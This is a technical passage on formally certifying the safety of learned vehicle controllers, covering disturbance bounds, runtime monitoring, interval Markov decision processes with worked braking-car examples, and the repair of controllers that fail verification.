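Even when violations are very rare, the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps. In one simulation, the disturbance fell outside a fixed bound in only 0.037 per cent of steps. The probability of at least one violation was about 4 per cent over 100 steps and 31 per cent over 1,000 steps, or less than two minutes of driving at ten steps per second. Making violations extremely rare required a wider bound, which made the predicted sets two to three times as large.

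This weakens a certificate meant to hold for all future time. If each step has the same independent chance of a violation, however small, a violation will eventually occur.

Modares and colleagues prove a bound for their own method that does not require the steps to be independent. If the model has a probability of at most δ of leaving its set, and the disturbance has a probability of at most δ of leaving its set at each step, the predictions hold for *k* steps with a probability of at least 1 − (k + 1)δ. For 100 steps, this gives 89.9 per cent when δ is 0.1 per cent, but no guarantee when δ is 1 per cent.

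### Learning the disturbance

A learned model can estimate the disturbance at states the vehicle has not yet visited. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) subtracts the predicted motion from the measured motion and fits a Gaussian process to the differences. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both an estimate m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state *x*. The bound is then

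m(x) − zσ(x) ≤ disturbance ≤ m(x) + zσ(x)

For a single disturbance and 95 per cent confidence, *z* is 1.96. The interval is narrow where the vehicle has collected plenty of data and wide elsewhere.

The confidence level applies to each state separately. If an analyst computes such a bound at the centre of each of the braking car's 3,000 cells, about 150 of the bounds may be wrong on average, even if the statistical model is correct. A single wrong bound can remove the edge that leads to a collision.

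*Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a Gaussian process to predict where the centre and corners of each cell end up. It then draws edges from that cell to every cell that touches either the confidence box around the centre's end point or the smallest box around the corners' end points. The stated confidence applies only at the cell centres, and the edges cover the whole of every cell only if there is enough data.

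Yuan and Zhu also build a graph from a learned disturbance, for several robots that share a space. They enlarge each predicted successor by the time step times a multiple of σ, plus a margin for the grid. They then remove every command that could lead to a collision. They use the largest σ over all states and commands, so one poorly explored region of the state space adds edges throughout the graph.

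### Constant bounds and bounds that vary

A bound that depends on the state and the command can avoid this problem. Suppose the car's brakes always deliver a deceleration within 10 per cent of the command. The error is then at most 0.8 m/s² for a command of 8 m/s², and at most 0.2 m/s² for a command of 2 m/s². A constant bound would have to allow 0.8 m/s² everywhere, even when the car is coasting.

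In the growth bound, the analyst can use a different *w* for each cell and command. Like the matrix L, each *w* must cover every state the vehicle may pass through during the period.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, compared several kinds of bound on a simulated pendulum that must not tip too far from upright. They trained five neural networks on 300 samples of its motion and used the disagreement between the networks to set the bound at each state. They then computed the set of safe starting states with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

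| Treatment of the model's error | Resulting safe set |
|---|---|
| Ignored | Included unsafe states |
| Constant bound from conformal prediction | Empty |
| Bound that varies with the state | Smaller than with the bound below |
| Bound that varies with the state and the command | Entirely inside the true safe set |

The constant bound had to cover the worst errors anywhere in the state space, so no starting state could be proved safe.

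Wang and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot with a payload, which had to stay inside a rectangular area. A controller that ignored the model's error drove the robot out of the area from two starting states that it had classified as safe. With the varying bound, the robot stayed inside when it started from two nearby states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between networks may not reflect the true error accurately.

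### Independent and adversarial disturbances

A bound limits the size of the disturbance at each moment but does not specify how the disturbance changes over time. Graph proofs and Hamilton-Jacobi analyses, such as the one in Akametalu's *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2018), therefore treat the disturbance as an adversary that picks the worst sequence of values.

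Suppose the controller commands braking of 6 m/s² at a speed of 11 m/s, and every tenth of a second the brake error takes a new, independent value between −1 and 1 m/s², with all values equally likely. The errors mostly cancel out, and the car stops after about 10.1 metres, give or take a quarter of a metre. The worst case of 12.1 metres would require the weakest possible braking in 22 periods in a row, which would practically never happen by chance.

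However, worn brakes are weak in every period, so their errors do not cancel out and the car may need the 12.1 metres. The adversarial assumption covers this case, but it makes the proof more cautious than necessary for disturbances that vary independently, such as vibration.

### Too wide or too narrow

*A General Safety Framework* describes the choice of a bound as a trade-off between risk and conservativeness. A wide bound may leave too small a safe set for the vehicle to do its job, and a narrow one may be false. For the braking car, the trade-off looks like this:

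| Assumed weakest braking | Stopping distance from 11 m/s | Stopping distance from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 7.6 m | 25 m |
| 5 m/s² | 12.1 m | 40 m |
| 3 m/s² | 20.2 m | 66.7 m |
| 1 m/s² | 60.5 m | 200 m |

If the car is 20 metres from the obstacle at 11 m/s, no controller can be certified if the bound allows braking as weak as 3 m/s². A bound that includes ice would limit the car to about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) at that distance. A bound that assumes braking of at least 8 m/s² would allow controllers that brake far too late on a wet road to be certified.

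The analyst can also widen the bound until the proof fails, as Julian and Kochenderfer did with pilot and turn-rate errors. Comparing the widest provable bound with recorded disturbances shows how much margin remains for unexpected ones.

### When the brakes are weaker than assumed

Suppose the car starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle at 11 m/s, and its certificate assumes at least 5 m/s². The actual outcome depends on what the brakes deliver:

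- At 5 m/s², the car stops with 7.9 metres to spare.
- At 4 m/s², it stops with 4.9 metres to spare.
- At about 3.03 m/s², it stops just short of the obstacle.
- At 2.5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 4.6 m/s.

The certificate covers only the first of these cases. If a bound is violated, the car won't necessarily crash, but the certificate doesn't show how much weaker the brakes could be before it does. The limit of 3.03 m/s² comes from a separate calculation, which is easy here because the car's stopping formula is simple. For a neural network and more complicated motion, the analyst would have to repeat the proof with wider bounds.

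A violation can take the car to a cell that has no edge from the previous one. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² for half a second, a car that starts with a gap of 20 metres and a speed of 11 m/s reaches 14.9 metres and 9.5 m/s, but the starting cell has edges only to cells with speeds up to 9 m/s.

If the search has already marked the new cell along some other path, the certificate covers the car again once the brakes work as assumed. Otherwise, the certificate no longer applies, even if the brakes recover.

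### Monitoring the bound while driving

A car can check the bound as it drives by comparing its measured deceleration with the commanded deceleration. Akametalu notes that practitioners usually skip this check once a controller is in use. His monitor computes a reliability margin, which is 1 when the disturbance is at the centre of its assumed range, 0 at the edge and negative outside. If the controller commands a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the assumed disturbance range is ±1 m/s², a measured deceleration of 5.5 m/s² gives a margin of 0.5, and 4.5 m/s² gives −0.5.

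When the margin falls to a chosen threshold, such as 0.1, the monitor shrinks the region in which the vehicle may operate freely. It does this by raising the minimum allowed safety value to the vehicle's current one. The safety value comes from the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis and could be, for example, the distance a braking car has left after stopping. A safety controller takes over whenever the vehicle reaches the new minimum. Akametalu proves that the vehicle stays safe if the bound still holds when the margin reaches the threshold and along the entire boundary of at least one region whose minimum lies between the old minimum and the new one.

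He tested the monitor on a quadrotor with a disturbance bound ten times smaller than the ±1.5 m/s² used in an earlier experiment. The disturbance exceeded this bound from the start, so the conditions for the proof did not hold. Without the monitor, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With it, the quadrotor detected the violation immediately and retreated to the region with the highest safety value. This prevented a crash, but the quadrotor stopped following its planned path.

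Recomputing the safe set with a new bound can take seconds or minutes, according to *A General Safety Framework*, so the vehicle needs a faster response in the meantime. The paper proposes handing control to the safety controller when the estimated probability that the bound holds at the current state drops below a threshold. This check is quick to compute but protects the vehicle only locally. A stronger version estimates the probability that the bound holds along an entire boundary, but standard numerical methods can handle only about 25 points at once.

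For the braking car, engineers could prepare a second certificate in advance for brakes that deliver at least 3 m/s². Suppose the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the expected 5 or more. After half a second, the car is 15 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 9 m/s. Even at 3 m/s², it would need only 13.5 metres to stop, so it can switch to the second certificate and keep braking.

If the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the gap after half a second is 14.8 metres, but the car needs 19 metres to stop. The best response depends on the cause. Worn brakes may deliver a fixed share of the commanded braking. If so, raising the command from 6 to 8 m/s² increases the braking to 3.3 m/s², and the car stops with about half a metre to spare. On ice, a stronger command does not help, and the car can only warn its passengers and reduce its speed before the impact.

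Measurement error also delays the alarm. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, a braking estimate from two readings a tenth of a second apart can be off by 2 m/s², twice the brake error that the proof allows. Comparing readings one second apart reduces this to 0.2 m/s², but by then a car that started braking at 11 m/s has travelled another 9 metres. The monitor also gets no data about the brakes while the car is coasting. A brief brake test early in the journey can reveal the problem while the car still has room to stop. So can an estimate of road friction that makes the controller brake sooner.

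## Graphs whose edges carry intervals of probability

If an analyst draws an edge wherever a movement is possible, a Gaussian brake error or gust connects every cell to every other, and the search always finds a route to a collision. Cutting off the distribution's tails, as Modares and colleagues did, makes the graph useful again, but the guarantee weakens with every step. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* raises a related objection that, in yes-or-no proofs for aircraft, one very unlikely sequence of accelerations makes the whole system count as unsafe.

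The graph's edges can instead carry probabilities, which are used to bound the chance of a collision. The exact probabilities are rarely available, because they differ between states in the same cell and often have to be estimated from limited data. Each edge therefore carries an interval of probabilities.

### The interval Markov decision process

An interval Markov decision process has a finite set of states (here, the cells) and a finite set of actions. For every cell *s*, action *a* and successor *s′*, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* under *a*. A list of probabilities *p* is admissible if each one lies within its interval and they add up to one. If the lower and upper limits are equal everywhere, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. If there are no actions to choose from, the model is an interval Markov chain, as *Data-Driven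 Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* notes.

An interval on a probability limits how often an outcome occurs. For example, the probability that the car ends the step at 7 to 8 m/s may lie between 0.48 and 0.68, even if the error behind that outcome is unbounded. An interval on a disturbance instead limits its size, so a brake error known to lie between −1 and 1 m/s² may take each value in that range with any frequency.

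A vehicle can face both random disturbances and unknown parameters. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone whose mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The likelihood of each value is unknown, so the paper treats the mass as a set of possibilities and only the wind as random. Each possible mass gives a different probability of reaching a particular cell, and the interval on the edge to that cell has to contain all of these probabilities.

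The plain graphs used so far are an extreme case in which every edge carries the interval from 0 to 1 and every missing edge has probability 0. The worst-case collision probability is then 1 if a route to a collision exists and 0 otherwise.

### The worst case in one cell

Suppose a car in a certain cell faces these possibilities at every step:

| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
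|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 0.02 |
| Reaches the goal | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Stays in the cell | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The highest probabilities add up to 1.22, so they cannot all apply at once. The worst admissible choice gives the collision its full 0.02. It then keeps the car in the cell as often as possible, because a car that stays faces the same risk again. The goal must receive at least 0.5, which leaves 0.48 for staying. If V is the probability of an eventual collision, then

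V = 0.02 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.48 × V

and V = 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8 per cent.

For a whole graph with a fixed controller, the analyst sets V to 1 in unsafe cells and 0 at the goal, and solves

V(s) = max over admissible p of Σ p(s′)V(s′)

for all the others. Robust value iteration starts with V = 0 in those cells and applies the formula repeatedly. In the example it gives 2 per cent, then 2.96, then 3.42, and approaches 3.8. The value after *k* rounds is the worst-case probability of a collision within *k* steps.

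The computer can find the maximum without a general optimisation program. It sorts the successors from most to least dangerous and gives each its lowest probability. It then distributes the remaining probability in that order, raising each successor to at most its upper limit. In the example, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.8. The collision gets 0.02 of the remaining 0.2, and staying gets 0.18.

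If the controller may choose its action, it picks the one with the smallest worst case:

V(s) = min over a of max over admissible p of Σ p(s′)V(s′)

Suppose the car can also drive slowly. At each step it then has a probability of 0 to 0.005 of colliding, 0.2 to 0.3 of reaching the goal and 0.7 to 0.8 of staying in the same state. The worst-case probability of a collision before the goal is 0.005/0.205, or about 2.4 per cent. Driving slowly cuts the risk per step by three quarters but the total risk by only a little more than a third, because the car takes more steps to reach the goal.

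When the controller is a trained network, the analysis cannot choose the action. If the network may issue any of several commands within a cell, the analysis must assume the most dangerous one, so the minimum over actions becomes a maximum.

Mathiesen (2026), in the Delft dissertation *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, proves by induction that the result also holds for the real system. If V bounds the risk over *k* steps from every state in every cell, then the new V bounds it over *k* + 1 steps, because the true probabilities for the next step are admissible and the worst admissible choice is at least as dangerous.

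### Intervals from known noise

If the noise distribution is known, the limits on an edge are the smallest and largest probabilities of reaching the target cell from any state in the starting cell. Take the braking car at 10 to 11 m/s with a command of 6 m/s² for half a second. Without any brake error, it ends at 7 to 8 m/s. Suppose the brake error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and stays constant during the step, so the final speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s:

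| Final speed (m/s) | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.023 | 0.477 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.477 | 0.683 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.023 | 0.477 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |

These intervals are wide only because the car may start anywhere in the cell. Smaller cells would narrow them.

With several state variables and nonlinear motion, Mathiesen first encloses the undisturbed end points in a box, then computes probability limits for each variable and multiplies them to get the limits for a cell. This method requires noise that acts independently on each variable, but in the braking car a single brake error changes both the gap and the speed. For half-second steps, the brake error cancels out of 4d + v, so the analyst could use that quantity and the speed as state variables instead. However, the line where the gap is zero would then no longer follow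 the cell boundaries.

### Intervals from samples

If the distribution is unknown, the limits must be estimated from recorded steps. The Clopper–Pearson method turns a count from independent trials into a confidence interval for the underlying probability. If none of 1,000 recorded steps ends in a particular cell, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.3 per cent. A graph needs many such limits to hold at once. If a total error probability of 5 per cent is divided equally among 10,000 limits, each may fail with a probability of only 0.0005 per cent, and the upper limit in this example rises to 1.2 per cent.

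The recorded steps also start from different points in a cell, and the limits must hold for every point in the cell. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, use a known Lipschitz constant to enclose the successors that other starting points could have reached under the same noise. To be sound, the lower limit may count only samples whose enclosure lies entirely in the target cell, and the upper limit must count every sample whose enclosure touches it.

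Badings and colleagues compared a graph that used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities with one that used confidence intervals. They computed the best controller for each graph and ran both controllers in 10,000 simulations. With exact probabilities, the drone reached its goal much less often than guaranteed, whereas with intervals its success rate stayed above the guarantee.

Perception errors can enter the graph in the same way. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied automatic emergency braking with the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator. They had to allow for both the uncertainty from limited data and a detection rate that changes with the car's state inside each cell, which they estimated by logistic regression. Their models were conservative in the experiments, unlike simpler baselines.

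### Confidence and probability together

A certificate computed from samples contains two numbers, such as "with 95 per cent confidence, the collision probability is at most 3.8 per cent". The 3.8 per cent bounds the chance that disturbances on a future trip cause a collision. The 95 per cent refers to the data collection. If many teams each recorded their own data and computed their own intervals, at least 95 per cent of them would obtain a correct set of intervals.

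Combining the two numbers gives a worst-case collision probability of about 8.7 per cent. This assumes that the intervals are wrong with a probability of 5 per cent, that a collision is certain if they are wrong, and that its probability is otherwise 3.8 per cent. The combined figure is an average over all the data sets a developer might have collected. In practice the developer has only one, and if the intervals computed from it are wrong, they are wrong for every car that relies on them.

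Very high confidence requires relatively few extra samples and only slightly lowers the certified safety probability. In a drone benchmark that Mathiesen reports, raising the confidence from 99 per cent to 99.9999999 per cent increased the number of samples from about 3.1 million to 3.4 million and lowered the certified safety probability from 98.9 to 98.1 per cent.

### Early certificates for learned controllers

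*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applied probabilistic analysis to collision-avoidance networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend. In the model, the aircraft reacts one second late and, for most advisories, accelerates against the advice 20 per cent of the time. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed.

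The method doesn't store intervals. Each combination of accelerations has an exact probability, but the aircraft may end up in any of several cells, and the analysis assigns the whole probability to the most dangerous one. This overestimate is enormous unless the cells are small where the danger changes quickly. In a simplified test with the intruder descending at 90 ft/s, the program split a cell whenever the risk differed too much between its possible successors:

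| Largest permitted difference in risk | Cells | Time (s) | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting for this reason | 340,000 | 157 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 37.2% |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 3.05% |
| 0.005, also between possible commands | 12 million | 6,336 | 2.68% |

A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million.

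For the full problem, the analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. From any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 6.05 per cent. This highest bound is for a cell in which both aircraft descend rapidly. If both start in level flight, the bound is 4.73 per cent. In the cases compared, the bounds were never below the collision rates found in 1,000 simulations per starting point, and were fairly close to them. Six per cent would be far too high for aircraft in service, but it reflects both a pessimistic model of the pilot and the remaining overestimate in the analysis.

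In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analysed a LiDAR-guided robot steered by a network with three hidden layers and 32 neurons in total. The robot's motion is linear with Gaussian noise. They took their cells from the noise-free LiDAR method by Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, and computed only upper limits on the probability of moving between cells. For each pair of cells, a solver checks whether any state in the first can lead to the second with a probability of at least *q*. If none can, *q* is a valid upper limit, and a binary search finds the smallest one.

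The upper limits on the transition probabilities out of a cell usually add up to more than one. Sun and colleagues therefore assign probability to the most dangerous successors first and stop when the total reaches one. They also merge target cells that lie far apart, because no single state can have a high chance of reaching both. Their bounds were tighter than those of an earlier interval method at horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps. When they compared the bounds for one cell with about 10,000 simulated trajectories, every bound was above the observed collision rate, but the gap widened with the horizon because each step adds an overestimate.

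These networks always give the same output for the same input. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses interval Markov decision processes to verify networks that choose their actions at random.

### What current tools can handle

Robust value iteration is now fast enough for graphs with tens of millions of edges. Mathiesen's program IntervalMDP.jl uses a graphics processor to sort the successors and assign their probabilities in parallel. On a graph with 42,634 states and 48 million transitions, it completed 200 steps in 30 seconds. The model checker PRISM took 1,235 seconds, and an older program, bmdp-tool, took 6,865. Storm and IMPaCT also support interval models.

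Memory is a harder limit, since a cell may have a positive probability of reaching every other cell, and the graph must store an interval for each one. A factored graph stores the intervals for each state variable separately. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, it needs 200 intervals for each cell and command instead of 10,000. For a linear system with seven variables and 2.1 million cells, Mathiesen's factored graph needed 2.3 gigabytes, while an ordinary graph would have needed an estimated 70 terabytes. Analysing the factored graph took almost four hours.

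Factored graphs also give tighter bounds, because they preserve the fact that the probabilities for each variable add up to one. The table shows the certified probability of success over ten steps, averaged over the starting cells:

| System | State variables | Ordinary intervals | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 2 | 21.3% | 26.9% |
| Car with a learned motion model | 3 | 21.6% | 36.2% |
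| Building climate control | 4 | 9.0% | 26.3% |
| Cart and pole with a neural motion model | 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% |

These figures are lower bounds on what the best controller can achieve. For the cart and pole, the upper bound averaged 76 percentage points higher, so even with 192,000 cells, the analysis left the best controller's performance largely undetermined.

Nazeri and colleagues extended factored graphs to unknown motion and unknown noise in November 2026. Factored graphs have fewer probabilities to estimate, so each interval gets a larger share of the error allowance. Their certified probabilities were up to 25 percentage points better than those from an ordinary interval graph, and they needed up to 23 times less memory. The method still requires the noise in each variable to be independent.

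### Intervals that contain zero

If an interval runs from zero to some positive number, the worst case may remove the edge. Suppose the car in the first example has a probability of 0 to 0.7 of reaching the goal at each step, instead of 0.5 to 0.7, and a probability of 0.3 to 1 of staying where it is. In the worst case, the car never reaches the goal, so V = 0.02 + 0.98V, and the only solution is V = 1. The bound on the probability of ever colliding rises from 3.8 to 100 per cent, even though the collision risk per step has not changed.

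*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) calls a graph stable if every edge either has a lower limit above zero or is impossible. The same edges then exist whatever admissible probabilities apply, so questions such as "does the vehicle reach its goal with probability one?" have the same answer as in an ordinary Markov decision process, and efficient methods for those processes still work. In an unstable graph, the adversary can choose which edges exist, and the analysis becomes a game. Tracking progress on requirements such as visiting two places infinitely often then takes a more restrictive kind of automaton, which can be exponentially larger.

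Whether an edge's lower limit can be zero depends on how the analyst builds the graph. Bahmani and colleagues show that enough samples give a stable graph if the motion is linear and known and only the noise is unknown. If the motion is nonlinear and unknown, the enclosures around the samples can create edges that no recorded step confirms, and the lower limits of these edges may be zero. Cleaveland and colleagues exclude intervals with a lower limit of zero from their definition because their model-checking algorithms require a fixed set of edges.

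For a collision within a fixed number of steps, zeros may loosen the bound but don't invalidate robust value iteration. Without a time limit, stopping too early can give an unsafe bound, even in a stable graph. In the first example, the value after three rounds is 3.42 per cent, which is below the true worst case of 3.8 per cent. Starting from V = 1 and working downwards would give a safe bound at every round, but V can get stuck above the true value. For a parked car that never moves, the formula reduces to V = V, so V stays at 1 although the car will never collide.

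Bahmani and colleagues avoid this by computing the probability of success, which a value rising from zero never overestimates. They also compute an upper value, multiply it by a factor slightly below one at each round, and stop when it meets the lower one. A second algorithm alternates between finding the worst probabilities for the current values and finding the best controller for those probabilities. It finds the exact answer, and in one example converged after about five rounds. They tested both algorithms on stable graphs of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 14.9 million transitions.

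### One trip and a whole fleet

Suppose the certified collision probability from a starting cell is 0.1 per cent per trip. If the model and the intervals are right, on average at most one trip in 1,000 from that cell ends in a collision. This guarantee is weaker than a worst-case certificate, which rules out a collision on every trip where disturbances stay within the bound.

A fleet that makes 1,000 such trips a day should average at most one collision a day. This average holds even if the trips depend on each other, but the number on a particular day may vary widely. If the trips are independent and the risk is exactly 0.1 per cent, five or more collisions happen on about one day in 270. Suppose instead that almost all the risk comes from ice, which affects every trip on one day in 100 and gives each a 10 per cent chance of a collision. The average is still one a day, but about 100 collisions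 happen on an icy day.

Dependence between the steps of a trip can make the certificate wrong. Suppose a car crashes only if its brakes are weak for three steps in a row, and recordings show weak braking in 10 per cent of steps. If the steps are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But suppose instead that one car in ten has worn brakes that are weak at every step. The recordings would show the same 10 per cent, but the risk for a randomly chosen car would be 10 per cent, a hundred times the computed figure. Perception errors can also be dependent, since a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

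The intervals must hold whatever has happened earlier in the trip. Some dependence on the past is harmless, because robust value iteration allows the probabilities to change at every step in response to earlier events, as long as they stay inside their intervals. Worn brakes violate this condition because after one step of weak braking, the next is certain to be weak too. The analyst can widen the intervals to include that case or add brake wear to the state. The added variable gives a separate bound for worn brakes, but it makes the graph larger, and the controller can use the variable only if the car can measure the wear.

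Nazeri and colleagues explicitly assume that the noise at each step is independent of all earlier states and commands, and that its distribution never changes. Mathiesen leaves disturbances that change over time for future work. He also considers it an open question how to combine results for separate scenarios, such as dry and icy roads, into one assurance for all the conditions a vehicle will meet.

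## Changing or overriding a controller that fails the check

When a search finds a route to a collision, changing the last command before the impact often won't prevent it. For example, the toy car that starts with a gap of 8 and a speed of 3 coasts to (5, 3), which is already in the losing set. The mistake was coasting at (8, 3), two periods before the last command.

An engineer can repair the controller by changing its unsafe commands, or use reachability during training so that a new controller is safe from the start. The engineer can also leave the controller unchanged and add a filter that replaces unsafe commands while the vehicle is moving.

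### Repairing a controller cell by cell

Retraining a network on its failures can introduce new ones, because the weights it alters affect the network's commands everywhere. ReachECO (Kresse and colleagues, November 2026) instead changes the commands in individual cells. It is named after engineering change orders, the small patches chip designers use to correct a finished circuit.

The method needs a controller that gives one command per cell. Kresse and colleagues use Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which compare each measurement with a series of thresholds, pass the results (each 0 or 1) through layers of small lookup tables, and set the command by the number of 1s in the output. All states between the same thresholds produce the same results, so the thresholds divide the state space into cells with one command each. Engineers can still train the controller by gradient descent,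 the standard method for neural networks.

For the toy car, the repair would go as follows:

1. Search forward. The car goes from (8, 3) to (5, 3), then to (2, 2) or (2, 1). From (2, 2), the next step is a collision.
2. Look for another command at (2, 2). Neither command avoids the collision, so record the cell as lost.
3. Go back one period and look one period further ahead. At (5, 3), the car needs a command that allows two safe periods whatever the brakes do. It has none.
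4. Go back again. At (8, 3), the car needs three safe periods. Braking leads to (5, 2) or (5, 1), and the car can continue safely from both.
5. Change the command at (8, 3) to braking and search forward again. The search now reaches a fixed point without a collision.

The commands in the other 31 cells stay as they were.

ReachECO follows boxes instead of whole cells and merges boxes that fall into the same cell to save time. Merging can cause false alarms and obscures which earlier box led to a failure, so when ReachECO finds a failure, it repeats the relevant steps without merging. If the failure disappears, it keeps those boxes separate from then on.

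Different failures may require different commands in the same cell, since one path might be safe only if the car steers left there and another only if it steers right. The program therefore stores every safe continuation it has found for each failure. A solver then looks for one command per cell that satisfies all the stored requirements and stays close to the original controller. If the solver finds no solution, the program goes further back along the conflicting paths. When it can go back no further, it returns "unknown".

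Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete even in simple graph games, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The solver therefore spends up to 60 seconds improving a repair and then accepts the best one it has found. The patch adds a stored correction to the controller's command when the state lies in a repaired cell and leaves the command unchanged otherwise.

### What the theorems cover

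Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller ReachECO returns is certified for the chosen number of periods, or for all time if the search reached a fixed point. The theorem assumes that the boxes enclose every real motion, including motion between controller updates. None of the three benchmarks includes a disturbance. To certify a car with uncertain brakes, an engineer would have to enlarge the boxes to cover every motion the brakes could produce.

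They also prove that the program always stops and that it is complete in a limited sense. If some assignment of one command per cell passes the verifier's own check for the full number of periods, the program will return a certified controller, provided it tries every command and the solver never runs out of time.

The completeness theorem does not help if a safe controller fails the check because the boxes are too large, or if safety requires smaller cells. Kresse and colleagues also call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", because there may be too many commands to try. If the search uses a shorter list of commands, the theorem guarantees a repair only if one exists using those commands. A result of "unknown" therefore does not show that no repair exists.

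### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for a car approaching a slower one. Before repair, they caused collisions in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. ReachECO certified all five repaired versions as safe for all time. The benchmark lets the car brake at 100 m/s², more than ten times what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt, so the results are more informative about computing time than about real cars.

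Knowing which states are already lost saves most of that time, because the program can stop looking ahead as soon as it reaches one. The table gives the average time for verification and repair with starting gaps of up to 30 metres:

| What the program knows or tries | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| Does not record lost states | 163 |
| Records lost states as it finds them | 29 |
| Also starts with lost states computed in advance | 11 |
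| Records lost states and tries only full braking | 5 |
| Starts with the exact losing set | 3 |

For gaps of up to 100 metres, Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with other ways to correct a controller:

| Method | Given the exact losing set | Certified | Time (s) | States with a changed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Retraining on failures found by BBReach | Yes | Yes | 25 | 96.9% |
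| Retraining on failures found by NCubeV | Yes | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| Patch network (REASSURE) | Yes | No | 88 | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning with a safety reward (STLGym) | No | No | 47 | 41.4% |

Teuber and colleagues used the NCubeV verifier for vertical aircraft advisories. The comparison is uneven because the methods that used NCubeV, REASSURE and STLGym started from an ordinary neural network that was already safer than most of the other controllers. REASSURE changed the fewest states, but NCubeV could not check the patched network. Fine-tuning with STLGym never removed all the collisions.

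### A car with no failures in 1,000 runs

The simulated car Car2D must steer around two rectangular obstacles. Its original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the reachability analysis could not certify it. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of its 40,000 cells, and the new version passed the check. The program examined 1,358 situations one step ahead, 88 two steps ahead and seven three steps ahead. The sampled runs almost never entered some of the repaired cells, so more simulation of the same kind would have provided little evidence about them. The original controller may have been safe there, in which case the repair only removed a false alarm.

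In a spacecraft docking task, one of three controllers needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third broke the speed limit in about a quarter of sampled runs and needed 3,309 changes. These affected less than 0.001 per cent of its cells, but the patch was almost as large as the original circuit. Finding and checking the changes took about an hour. Kresse and colleagues say the most important remaining challenge is handling systems with more state variables.

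### Training inside a safe family of controllers

In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) build the graph before training the network. They use the fact that a ReLU network applies a linear formula in each region of the state space. For example, the small braking network from earlier uses two formulas, 2v − d + 8 and 8, in the cell with gaps of 20 to 21 m and speeds of 10 to 11 m/s.

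Each edge in Sun and Shoukry's posterior graph belongs to a set of formulas, rather than to a command as in the graphs described so far. For braking commands of the form k₁v + k₂d + k₃, one set might allow k₁ from 0 to 2, k₂ from −1 to 0 and k₃ from 8 to 9. The method computes every state the vehicle can reach in one step from a cell under any formula in the set, and draws edges to all the cells this region touches. A backward search from the obstacles then removes cells as in the game for the losing set, but with sets of formulas in place of commands. Each remaining cell has at least one set that keeps the vehicle among the remaining cells.

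The example set contains both formulas of the small network, but it also contains 8 − d, which would make the car accelerate towards the obstacle. Such a wide set would probably fail the graph check. Sun and Shoukry therefore used at least 160 smaller sets in their robot simulations. As a result, the formulas that a network uses within one cell must be similar.

Sun and Shoukry train a separate small network for each cell. After training, a linear program adjusts the last layer until every formula the network uses in the cell belongs to the chosen set, while keeping the change in the commands small. They prove that the combined network avoids the obstacles at every time step from every remaining cell, regardless of how well the training went. The theorem does not rule out collisions between time steps. The adjustment also does not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, which requires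 a separate check.

In a simulation of a wheeled robot using 552 cells, computing the reachable sets and the graph took a little over two minutes, and training took about eight. Sun and Shoukry also trained ordinary networks with up to three hidden layers of 128 neurons on the same data. For each network, they found starting states that led to collisions, while their own controller was safe from the same states. They also drove a small robot car around a track for several laps, after adding a bounded disturbance to the model to account for modeling errors.

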